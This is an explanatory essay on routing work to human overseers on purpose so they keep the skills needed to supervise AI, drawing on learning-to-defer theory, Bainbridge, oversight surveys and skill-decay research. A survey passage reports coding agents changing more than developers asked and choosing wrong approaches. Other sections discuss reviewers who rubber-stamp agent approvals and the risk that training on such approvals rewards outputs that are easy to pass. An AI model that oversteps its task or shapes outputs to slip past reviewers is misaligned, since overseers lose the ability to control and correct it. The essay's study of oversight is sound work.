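# Routing work to humans on purpose to keep overseers competent

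## How deferral rules work and why they can leave overseers without practice

Many organisations split work between an AI model and people. A hospital may let a model read the clear chest X-rays and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Large online platforms let an algorithm remove obvious abuse while human moderators judge the rest. A deferral rule decides whether the model or a human handles each case. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that trains a system both to answer cases and to decide which ones to hand to a human expert.

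The people who receive deferred cases are often also responsible for overseeing the model, by checking its work, correcting it or taking over from it. A rule that gives each case to whoever is more likely to get it right will send people less work as models improve, and they may lose the skills they need for oversight through lack of practice. One possible remedy is practice routing, which means deliberately sending people cases the model could handle so that they stay skilled. To judge this remedy, readers need to know what ordinary deferral rules optimise and what they leave out.

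### The classifier, the rejector and the rule

Classifiers that can decline to answer date from the 1950s. In the older scheme, known as rejection learning, every refusal carries the same fixed penalty, no matter who takes the case next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced that penalty with the loss the human would incur on the case, and named the approach "learning to defer". Its example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the unpigmented kind. Rejection learning would pass those patients to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting unpigmented melanoma, the model should answer despite its low confidence, because the decision depends on how the model compares with the doctor.

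The formulation now usual comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. It has two parts. A classifier $h$ looks at a case $x$ and gives an answer. A rejector $r$ looks at the same case and outputs 0 to let the classifier's answer stand or 1 to hand the case to the expert. Write $y$ for the right answer and $m$ for the expert's answer. The combined loss counts one error whenever the party who decided was wrong:

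$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;+\;r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so exactly one of the two terms applies to each case. The average of $L$ over all cases is the error rate of the human and the model together.

The best classifier simply picks the likeliest answer. The best rejector compares two probabilities and defers when

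$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on this case, and the right side is the model's chance of being right if it gives its most likely answer $k$. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty $c(x)$ for using the expert's time, which is subtracted from the left side and makes deferral rarer. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and the loss is hard to minimise directly. Their training method therefore treats "defer" as one more possible answer and rewards it on past cases where the expert was right. They prove that the ideal solution to this easier problem is the rule above.

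In an invented example, a software company runs a review desk that handles 1,000 changes to its programs a day, 250 days a year. Either a model or one of six human reviewers judges each change safe or unsafe. For an edit to the code that calculates late fees, the model's most likely verdict is "safe", with an 80% chance of being right. Past records suggest that a reviewer judges changes of this sort correctly 90% of the time. Leaving the edit with the model would result in 0.20 errors on average, compared with 0.10 for a reviewer, so the rejector sends it to a reviewer. If the company counts the reviewer's time as equivalent to 0.05 errors, the reviewer's total rises to 0.15, which is still below the model's 0.20, so the decision stands. For a reworded error message, the model has a 99% chance of being right and the reviewer 96%, so the rejector leaves it with the model.

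### An expert whose accuracy never changes

Both the arithmetic and the theory behind it treat the reviewer's 90% accuracy as fixed. The optimal rule considers each case separately and assigns it to whichever party has the lower expected loss. This minimises the total loss only if sending a case to the reviewer doesn't change the reviewer's accuracy on any other case. Under that condition, routing cannot affect the reviewer's future skill, so sending a case for practice can only be a waste.

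The founding papers explicitly treat the human as fixed. Madras and colleagues define the human as "a fixed, unknown black-box". Mozannar and Sontag draw the expert's answers from a single distribution that depends on the case and its true label, but not on what the expert has been doing lately. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) name a fixed human who does not learn as one of the two assumptions that characterise learning to defer, and find much the same assumption across most of the neighbouring literature.

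Researchers assume a static human expert partly because it keeps the mathematics tractable. Bordt and von Luxburg study a machine and a human who must learn to work together, each with information the other lacks. In the general problem, the machine may have to try its possible strategies more or less one by one. If the human is fixed and the machine can only answer or defer, the machine can compare many strategies at once, and the reward it loses while learning grows only with the logarithm of their number. Dropping the assumption of a static expert would probably make the problem harder in some way.

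*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the standard approaches learn the deferral rule offline, from a fixed set of labelled cases. Such a dataset records how good the experts were when it was collected. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) says that traditional methods treat the expert as static, and offers a method for tracking an expert whose accuracy changes, for instance with fatigue.

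Suppose the reviewers at the software desk get rusty, and their chance of judging the late-fee change correctly slips from 90% to 78%. If the company re-estimates their accuracy, the rule now leaves such changes with the model, which is right 80% of the time. The reviewers then see fewer of them and may get rustier still. If the company does not re-estimate, the rule keeps sending these changes to the reviewers based on the old 90% figure, even though the model is now more accurate. Leaving the changes with the model is correct by the rule's own standard, because the model is currently the better judge, but the loss does not count the value of having skilled reviewers next year.

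The mix of cases that a deferral rule sends to people can change how accurately they judge them, at least within a single session. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, using images that a deferral system had passed on. One group saw an even mix, another saw 90% smooth galaxies and a third saw 90% non-smooth. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% in the even mix but 62% where smooth ones dominated, although all the groups' smooth images came from the same pool. The likeliest explanation, which the researchers offer tentatively, is that people who have given the same answer many times in a row begin to doubt it and wrongly switch. The participants were amateurs who got no feedback, and their accuracy did not change over the 150 trials, so the experiment doesn't show whether skill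 grows with practice or fades without it.

At least one paper estimates how much work people lose as models improve. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured how often people correctly judged factual statements as true or false when shown an AI's probability, then worked out which statements an accuracy-maximising policy would leave to them. In the August 2026 version, that share falls from 45.5% with GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, to 13.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol using web search. Part of the drop comes from a change in how the researchers extracted probabilities from the models. With the same method for both models and no web access, the share falls from 33.2% to 14.2%. The human share also contributes less. With Sol and web search, the best mixed policy beats full automation by only 0.4 percentage points.

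Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier work on dividing cases for ignoring how people's beliefs and effort respond to the cases they receive, and their own method allows for both. But when they project results for the newer model, they assume that the relation between the AI's stated probability and human accuracy stays as measured. The projection therefore treats people who would judge 13.9% of statements as no less capable than those who judged 45.5%.

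### Bainbridge's argument about automation and practice

The worry that automation erodes the skill it still depends on is much older than learning to defer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, focusing on chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

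Taking over a process requires skill, and physical skill deteriorates without use. An experienced operator moves the process to a new setting smoothly and quickly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a screen may now perform like a beginner. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant and the right response is probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has less from lack of practice.

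Bainbridge extends the point from manual skill to knowledge, which matters more for people who review code or X-rays. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. They develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they don't retain classroom teaching without exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

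Operators who only monitor an automatic system still need practice. If their job is to call a supervisor when something looks wrong, the supervisor needs practice too. Monitors also have to judge whether the output is acceptable, even though the company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called that an impossible task. Some of this applies less neatly to a review desk, where a reviewer can spend a quarter of an hour on a change and doesn't have to stop a reactor within seconds. But the point that knowledge depends on use still applies reasonably well.

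She suggested letting the operator take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that suggestion is "laughable", providing practice on a simulator. She added, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her short paper is based on studies of operators and gives no rate for the loss of skill. Only measurement can show whether doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI help, or programmers who review code with it, lose skill at a rate that matters.

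Bainbridge observed that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of experience as part of normal work, and a deferral rule that regularly hands over demanding cases may provide similar practice. But the number of deferred cases shrinks as the model improves, and those cases are an odd sample of the work. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on a set of chest X-rays in which the condition of interest was rare. When set to defer about 10% of cases overall, the systems deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. The errors an overseer has to catch in the cases the model keeps are among those that looked easy, and skill at the odd cases may or may not transfer to them.

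### The proposal to send people work on purpose

In February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind revived Bainbridge's remedy in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a broad framework for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another and to people. Citing Bainbridge, they warn of de-skilling, in which people may remain accountable for outcomes while losing the hands-on experience needed to deal with critical failures. They think this is especially likely where there is a systematic bias in which tasks go to humans. They suggest that a delegation system should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving humans some tasks it would not otherwise have given them, specifically to maintain their skills.

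That is the whole proposal. It is qualified with "perhaps" and includes no number of tasks, no method for choosing them and no test of whether they work. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest keeping experts engaged by asking them to write out their reasons or imagine in advance how a decision might fail. They also want systems to give junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability. This last idea is for people who don't yet have a skill, whereas practice routing, as used here, is for people who already have one.

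Deferring to a human because the model is unsure resembles routing work for practice, but it has a different purpose. It is meant to protect the case at hand, because somebody believes the human will do better on it. A practice case lacks that justification, since the model would probably have done as well or better, and any benefit would come later, on other cases. In the same paper, Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting low-stakes or low-uncertainty tasks run without interruption and involving people as uncertainty rises. Practice routing is a deliberate exception to that advice.

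Under the other arrangement, humans approve everything the model does, but this can still leave them short of practice. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many verification requests may start approving by rule of thumb, without real engagement. Approving a verdict already on the screen is also a different exercise from reaching one, which an overseer must do when the model is wrong or unavailable. The software desk doesn't have enough staff for this arrangement anyway. A proper review takes 15 minutes, so reviewing 1,000 changes a day would take 250 hours, and six people working eight hours each have 48.

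The desk's ordinary deferral rule sends reviewers 30 changes a day, and the model decides the other 970. The model gets 1% of those 970 wrong. A reviewer in good practice would get 4% of them wrong, and one out of practice would get 10% wrong. The company is considering sending reviewers another 50 of the 970 each day, purely for practice. The practice share, meaning the fraction of all cases sent to humans for practice, would then be 5%.

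| Per day | Ordinary rule | With practice routing |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the model decides alone | 970 | 920 |
| Changes deferred under the ordinary rule | 30 | 30 |
| Practice cases | 0 | 50 |
| Changes per reviewer | 5 | about 13 |
| Review time per reviewer | 1 hour 15 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The optimal rule would leave all 50 changes to the model, because even a practised reviewer is four times as likely as the model to get such a change wrong, and an unpractised one is ten times as likely. By sending them to people, the company would accept worse decisions on those changes and spend 12.5 hours a day on reviewing, so that it has reviewers who err 4% of the time instead of 10% when it needs them. The figures don't establish that 50 changes a day would be enough practice to reach 4%, or that 10 would be too few.

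## Deciding which skills overseers need to keep

Before the software company sends its reviewers 50 extra changes a day, it has to decide which skills it wants them to keep. An overseer may have three different jobs, and practice at one may do little to maintain skill at another.

An overseer's most obvious job is doing the task when the AI is unavailable. This requires the whole skill, from reading the case to giving an answer, and enough speed to be useful. Doing the task by hand is direct practice for this job, as long as the practice cases resemble those that would arrive in an outage.

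Detecting errors in the AI's output is a different job. The overseer has to know what a right answer looks like and where wrong ones tend to hide. Manual work keeps up the knowledge but gives less practice at the searching, because someone who writes code all day is not hunting for faults in code that somebody else wrote. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, keep the two abilities apart in a mathematical model. A worker hands a task to an AI, checks the result and redoes the task after noticing an error. The chance of a right final answer is

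$$p_a+(1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

where $p_a$ is the AI's chance of being right, $\phi$ is the chance that the worker notices an error and $p_w$ is the worker's chance of getting the task right by hand. Suppose the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker notices 80% of its errors. A worker who does the task correctly 75% of the time brings the total to 86%. If that worker's own accuracy falls to 50%, the total falls to 79%, even though the worker notices just as many errors. In practice people often send faulty work back to the AI instead of redoing it, but someone still has to recognise a good repair. The model treats noticing and doing as separate quantities, so it cannot settle whether doing the task keeps people good at noticing.

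The third job is judging when to trust the AI. For this, reviewers need to understand the task and also know which cases the AI gets wrong and whether it is right more often when it is more confident. They learn this about the AI by comparing its answers with the correct ones, not from manual work alone, so a practice case helps with this job only if the reviewer sees both answers afterwards.

### What overseers do in practice

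Studies suggest that people who supervise AI systems do much of their work before there is any output to check. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with some independence. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, worked out a plan with it and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent work.

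They also took shortcuts in their reviews. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and others skimmed. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, and one developer shipped a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so closer monitoring may be more common elsewhere.

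A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). To notice any of these problems, a developer must understand the purpose of the work, not just be able to spot a faulty line.

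Agents also ask permission to act, for example to run a command or open a file. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Careful code review therefore doesn't seem to guarantee careful review of permission requests. Among all respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, also cites earlier research in which most of the AI-generated code submissions received no human review.

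People who are new to overseeing may do the opposite and repeat all of the AI's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 experienced graders to oversee an AI that had marked student tests, giving them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, and all four groups concluded that this was inefficient. They then proposed checking selected cases, such as answers with zero or full marks and students whom the AI had narrowly failed.

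Regrading everything is poor oversight, but it exercises the skill of grading much more than the selective checking that the graders preferred. Developers who move from writing code to approving plans likewise get less practice at coding, and some seem aware of this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they sometimes work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. An organisation that wants to preserve the right skills should therefore look at what its overseers do each day and identify the skills they no longer use but would need in an emergency.

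### A test for keeping a skill

Keeping every old skill would defeat the purpose of automation. A skill is worth keeping if it lets a person add information that the AI lacks and that no other check independent of the AI supplies, or if the AI could fail or become unavailable when the work cannot wait.

Comparing accuracy doesn't answer the question about information, because a less accurate person may still know something the model doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this. Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $\hat Y$ for the expert's judgement and $X$ for the information available to the algorithm. If the expert adds nothing, then

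$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

which means that once $X$ is known, the expert's judgement gives no further clue to the outcome.

At the software desk, $X$ could be the model's stated probability that a change is safe. The company would collect past changes that reviewers had judged without seeing the model's verdict, and pair changes with the same stated probability. It would then swap the reviewers' verdicts within randomly chosen pairs and count the errors again. If the reviewers knew nothing beyond the model's probability, the swaps should make no systematic difference to the number of errors. Suppose the company shuffles the verdicts this way 999 times and only nine shuffled sets have as few errors as the real one. A result that extreme would occur about 1% of the time if the reviewers were adding nothing.

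Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians who decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The physicians added information that a standard risk score did not use, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. A person and a model can do better together only if the person passes the test, but passing doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a way to combine them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise ties the value of collaboration to how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's.

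A model can be unavailable without a complete outage. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% of developers reported hitting a usage limit before finishing a task. A model may also be running normally but face a case unlike anything in its training.

Other checks can be less independent than they seem. Tests written by the same agent that wrote the code may share its misunderstanding of the task. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement offers some reassurance, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two leading models, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and models.

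Most doctors can probably give up the skill of calculating chemotherapy doses by hand. In *Neverskilling*, the physician Grover argues that electronic prescribing systems now do this routinely, and that most educators would not insist on the manual method if the systems are robust, audited and backed by safety checks. This is one physician's opinion, but the answers to the three questions support it. A doctor who applies the same formula as the software to the same weight and height adds no information. Audits and safety checks can catch faults in the software without relying on its answer. A hospital still needs a plan for outages, though a backup calculator may work better than a doctor who last did the calculation years ago. Doctors also still need to recognise an absurd dose, since correct software will give a wrong answer if someone enters the wrong weight.

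Grover lists clinical reasoning among the skills that doctors cannot easily hand over, because they need their own understanding of an illness to recognise when a suggested treatment doesn't fit the patient. A doctor may also learn something in conversation that never reaches the record. If the system fails, a deteriorating patient cannot wait for it to return. A colleague could check a treatment plan independently, but would need the same skill to do so, so the hospital has to make sure somebody keeps it.

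The desk's case falls in between. If the model went down, the six reviewers could handle 192 of the day's 1,000 changes unaided. That would cover urgent repairs, but most other work would have to wait. The company would have to measure whether the reviewers add information on normal days.

### When the model is better than the experts

All of this assumes human judgement is good enough to be worth consulting. Where models outperform experts, an expert who disagrees with the model is usually wrong. Practice would then preserve a skill that usually does harm when someone uses it to overrule the model.

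In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. After checking with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in each case the model's answer matched the corrected solution. An overseer who enforced the original answer key would have replaced correct results with incorrect ones.

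Results in medicine are similar. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without it. The same paper summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare-disease care, the model alone succeeded from start to finish in 21.3% of cases, physicians using it in 10.0%, and unaided physicians in 0.8%. The physicians using the model had committed to their own assessment before they saw the model's, so forming an independent view first did not keep them from doing worse than the model alone.

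Overruling the model often goes wrong at the desk because reviewers err more often than the model does. On the 50 daily practice changes, the model errs 1% of the time and a practised reviewer 4%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will correctly dispute the model's verdict about once every two days and wrongly dispute it about twice a day. The practised reviewer is therefore right in only one dispute in five, and a reviewer out of practice, who errs 10% of the time, is right in one in twelve.

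But a disagreement can be a reason to look again rather than to overrule. In this example, nearly all of the model's errors on the 50 changes fall among the two or three that the reviewer disputes each day. A second look at those few takes little time, provided somebody can tell who is right. The physicists did much the same when they noticed a mismatch, consulted the specialists and worked out that the specialists were wrong, which took expertise in the subject. The episode is strong evidence against deferring to experts automatically, but weaker evidence that nobody needs expertise.

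People who can't outperform the model on a whole task can also check parts of it. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a published paper although the question specified different data. A physicist could notice this by comparing the two, without doing a day of calculation. Weaker models applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem, an error that Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have found obvious. GPT-6 Astra made no such errors on 49 of the 50 problems, so this reply becomes weaker as models improve.

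Skills concerned with specifications and consequences may remain useful for longer. The benchmark consists of well-defined questions with answers that a program can check, whereas in research somebody has to choose the question first. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at switching to a better problem when the original proves too hard, and that the problems agents propose often dwell on uninteresting details. They also say supervisors should now give new researchers calculations like the benchmark's only if everyone understands that the aim is to work through the problem, not to obtain the result. This resembles the reasoning behind practice routing, though it concerns people who are still learning the skill.

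Another reply is that a model's errors may differ from a person's. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items relevant to AI safety, such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Groups of three unassisted people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. No method they tried came near that, and across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. The researchers deliberately picked tasks on which models make mistakes, so the result doesn't apply to work where a model is right 98% of the time.

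An earlier study, whose model was stronger relative to its human raters, found less to gain from combining their answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, and combining their answers improved on the model by 0.4 percentage points. Both experiments used people recruited online, and trained specialists might add more.

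In Shi and colleagues' study, raters correctly answered 20.6% of the items the model had got wrong when they saw several possible answers suggested by the model, compared with 36.7% when they worked alone. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that any information people have that the model lacks is easiest to obtain before they see the model's answer. They can only provide it then if they can still do the task alone.

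The objection therefore holds against keeping a skill just because experts used to need it, and against letting experts overrule a better model by default. It is weakest where people set the goal, have information about the situation that the model lacks, or have to take over from the model. Which skills overseers need depends on the model, so an organisation should repeat the test when it adopts a new one.

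### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work of overseeing erodes the skills an organisation would want it to maintain. Their position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment.

Overseers need attention, critical judgement, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing and skill in the underlying task. Current agents repeatedly ask for approval and produce more material than people can examine, so people fall back on quick judgements. They also do less of the task themselves and lose the skill to judge it. If developers train agents on human approval, careless approvals may reward outputs that are easy to approve without checking, which would make the next round of oversight worse.

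The premise about demands is sound for any overseer who has to correct errors as well as notice them, as the model by Huang and colleagues illustrates. The premise about strain also has reasonable support. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, although 83% said agents had reduced their workload.

It is harder to establish whether scrutiny declines over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest reviews and their latest. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more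 lenient across the board. They may have grown careless about agents, or the agents' code may have improved and needed fewer comments. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is weak evidence that better code was not the whole explanation. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule out that it was.

Reviewers may become careless without losing skill. A tired reviewer who approves a bad change to the billing code on Friday afternoon may catch it easily on Monday morning, but someone who has forgotten how that code works will miss it on both days. Breaks and shorter shifts help the tired reviewer, while practice helps the one who has forgotten. Mitchell and colleagues discuss both problems and propose remedies for each, but their slogan doesn't distinguish between them. The surveys and review records describe how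 people behave while supervising agents, but include no test of whether the same people could still do the work unaided.

Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies from other settings and on people's own accounts as evidence that people actually lose ability. One of the studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a programmer misses more faults. Experiments with pilots and doctors offer more direct evidence. The last premise, about training on careless approvals, describes a plausible mechanism, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential".

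They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a longer plan. This explains why adapting may be harder, but not why it should fail. Better tools could reduce the load, but they would not replace lost practice, even for an attentive overseer.

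For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations require overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI and rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. They do not specify how often.

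## Estimating how fast unused skills fade

How often overseers need to practise without AI depends on how fast their skill fades. If reviewers at the software desk could go two years without judging a routine change and still be good at it, a yearly refresher would be more than enough. If they lost much of their ability in two months, the company would need to give them practice nearly all the time.

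For more than a century, psychologists have measured skill decay, the loss of a learned skill during a period without use. Most of their studies look at people who stop doing a task altogether, which is simpler than the case of a pilot or doctor who keeps working with automation.

### Measuring skill after a gap

In the basic experiment, researchers train people on a task, either for a fixed number of sessions or until they reach a set standard, and test them at the end. The participants then go without the task for days, months or occasionally years before taking the test again. The drop in their score is the estimate of decay.

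Wijlens, Zaal and Pool trained 38 complete beginners to correct roll and pitch in a manual control task, as a pilot does. They divided the participants into three groups matched on performance and control behaviour, and retested the first group after six months without practice. Separate groups are useful when a study includes more than one gap, because a test is also practice. If the same people are tested after one month and again after six, the first test may reduce the skill loss measured at six months.

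Some studies count errors and others count seconds, so researchers who want to combine them convert each result to a common unit, usually called $d$:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean score after the gap}-\text{mean score at the end of training}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean. A negative $d$ means that people got worse. Tatel (2023) illustrates the scale in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. When $d$ is −1, a person who was average at the end of training drops to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group, and a person at the 90th percentile drops to about the 61st.

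The unit has a drawback for anyone planning a refresher, because it doesn't give the number of extra mistakes. Suppose the desk's reviewers slip from 96% correct to 90%. $d$ would be −2 if the standard deviation of their individual accuracy were 3 percentage points, but −1 if it were 6 points.

### Two attempts to combine the evidence

The best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. According to Tatel's dissertation, it found that average performance hardly changed when people were retested within a day of training ($d$ = −0.01), but fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A table in the dissertation gives the latter figure as 1.27 instead. Either way, the estimate rests on three data points.

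The results between these two extremes are much less regular. Tatel also repeated the 1998 analysis using only studies published by that year on skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube. The table shows both sets of results, with the number of data points in brackets.

| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, physical skills, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
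| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 results, people lost about as much in a week as in six months to a year. This is unlikely to be true of any one skill, because studies with short gaps used different tasks from studies with long ones, and some tasks were highly artificial, such as memorising nonsense syllables. In the repeat analysis, most of the early loss disappears and the loss after a year doubles. Calculating a monthly rate from either column would be unwise.

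For the main analysis, Tatel collected 1,352 results from 457 sources and treated the length of the gap as a continuous quantity, instead of sorting gaps into unequal bins. For accuracy, the best-fitting straight line was roughly

$$d(t)=-0.25-0.08\,t$$

where $t$ is the number of months without regular use. Average accuracy therefore falls by a full standard deviation in nine to 12 months. Speed fell by 0.06 standard deviations a month, as did scores that mix speed and accuracy. Tatel and the dissertation's adviser, Phillip Ackerman, later published a version with 1,344 results, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which gives the same monthly rates.

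Training had raised accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations. *Procedural skill retention and decay* puts the time to lose half of that gain, or about 0.75 standard deviations, at about 6.5 months. The equivalent time is about 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because the mixed scores came mostly from medical and dental tasks.

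These figures are somewhat less precise than they look. Nearly half of the gaps Tatel analysed were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. The length of the gap also explained only about 14% of the variation in true accuracy loss between studies. Two groups that go six months without practice can lose very different amounts of accuracy, depending on what they learned and how the researchers tested them.

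### What makes a skill fade faster or slower

The difference between cognitive and physical tasks is probably the most relevant one for overseers. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Judging a code change or an X-ray is almost entirely cognitive, so estimates based on physical skills may understate how much skill overseers lose.

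On the other hand, Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on tasks invented for the laboratory. Performance on complex tasks also tended to decline less than performance on simple ones, although many of those results were not statistically significant. This may be because complex tasks demand more attention and effort from learners. The real-world tasks were also more complex on average, so it is hard to tell which property matters. Code review is cognitive, complex and real-world, so these findings give conflicting predictions about how fast skill at it fades.

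The estimate also depends on whether the test measures accuracy or speed. In the 1998 analysis, accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations on average and speed by only 0.33. The gap is much narrower in Tatel's data, where the difference between the monthly rates of 0.08 and 0.06 could be due to chance. Skill loss is hard to measure partly because people can trade one for the other. A rusty reviewer might still get 96% of changes right by spending 25 minutes on each instead of 15. An accuracy test would show no loss, but at that pace the six reviewers would get through about 115 changes a day during an outage instead of 192.

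Instructions can affect how people trade speed against accuracy. When researchers told people to work fast, or to balance speed and accuracy, but then scored them on accuracy, the apparent loss was larger by 0.08 standard deviations a month. Tatel doubts that the instructions changed anyone's skill. More likely, people chose to be more careful on one occasion than on the other. A company that retests its reviewers should tell them what it will measure, and record both their verdicts and how long they take.

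The evidence that longer initial training slows skill loss is mixed. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning, which means training people beyond the point where they first become proficient, moderately improved retention ($d$ = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, though 87% of their studies did not report enough detail to judge. Thorough training may delay the need for a refresher, but these results give little reason to think it can replace one.

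Occasional practice during the gap looks more promising. About 10% of the accuracy results in Tatel's data came from people who had some chance to use the skill, such as access to a simulator or one earlier retest. Their accuracy declined by 0.06 standard deviations a month less than other people's, a large difference when the average decline is 0.08. There was no clear benefit for speed. Nobody assigned these chances at random across the studies, and Tatel could record only whether they existed, not how often or at what intervals people used them. The result supports the idea that a little practice spread over time slows decay, but it doesn't show how much practice is needed.

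### Why relearning is quick and how it distorts the estimates

Some of the earliest researchers experimented on themselves. In work published in 1906, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. In a study published in 1913, a team learned to type over five months of daily practice. One member tested himself again after 25 years without practice, and once more after 50 years, when he was over 80. Tatel recounts that people in these early studies usually did worse on their first attempts after the break than at the end of training, but took less time to recover the skill than they had taken to learn it.

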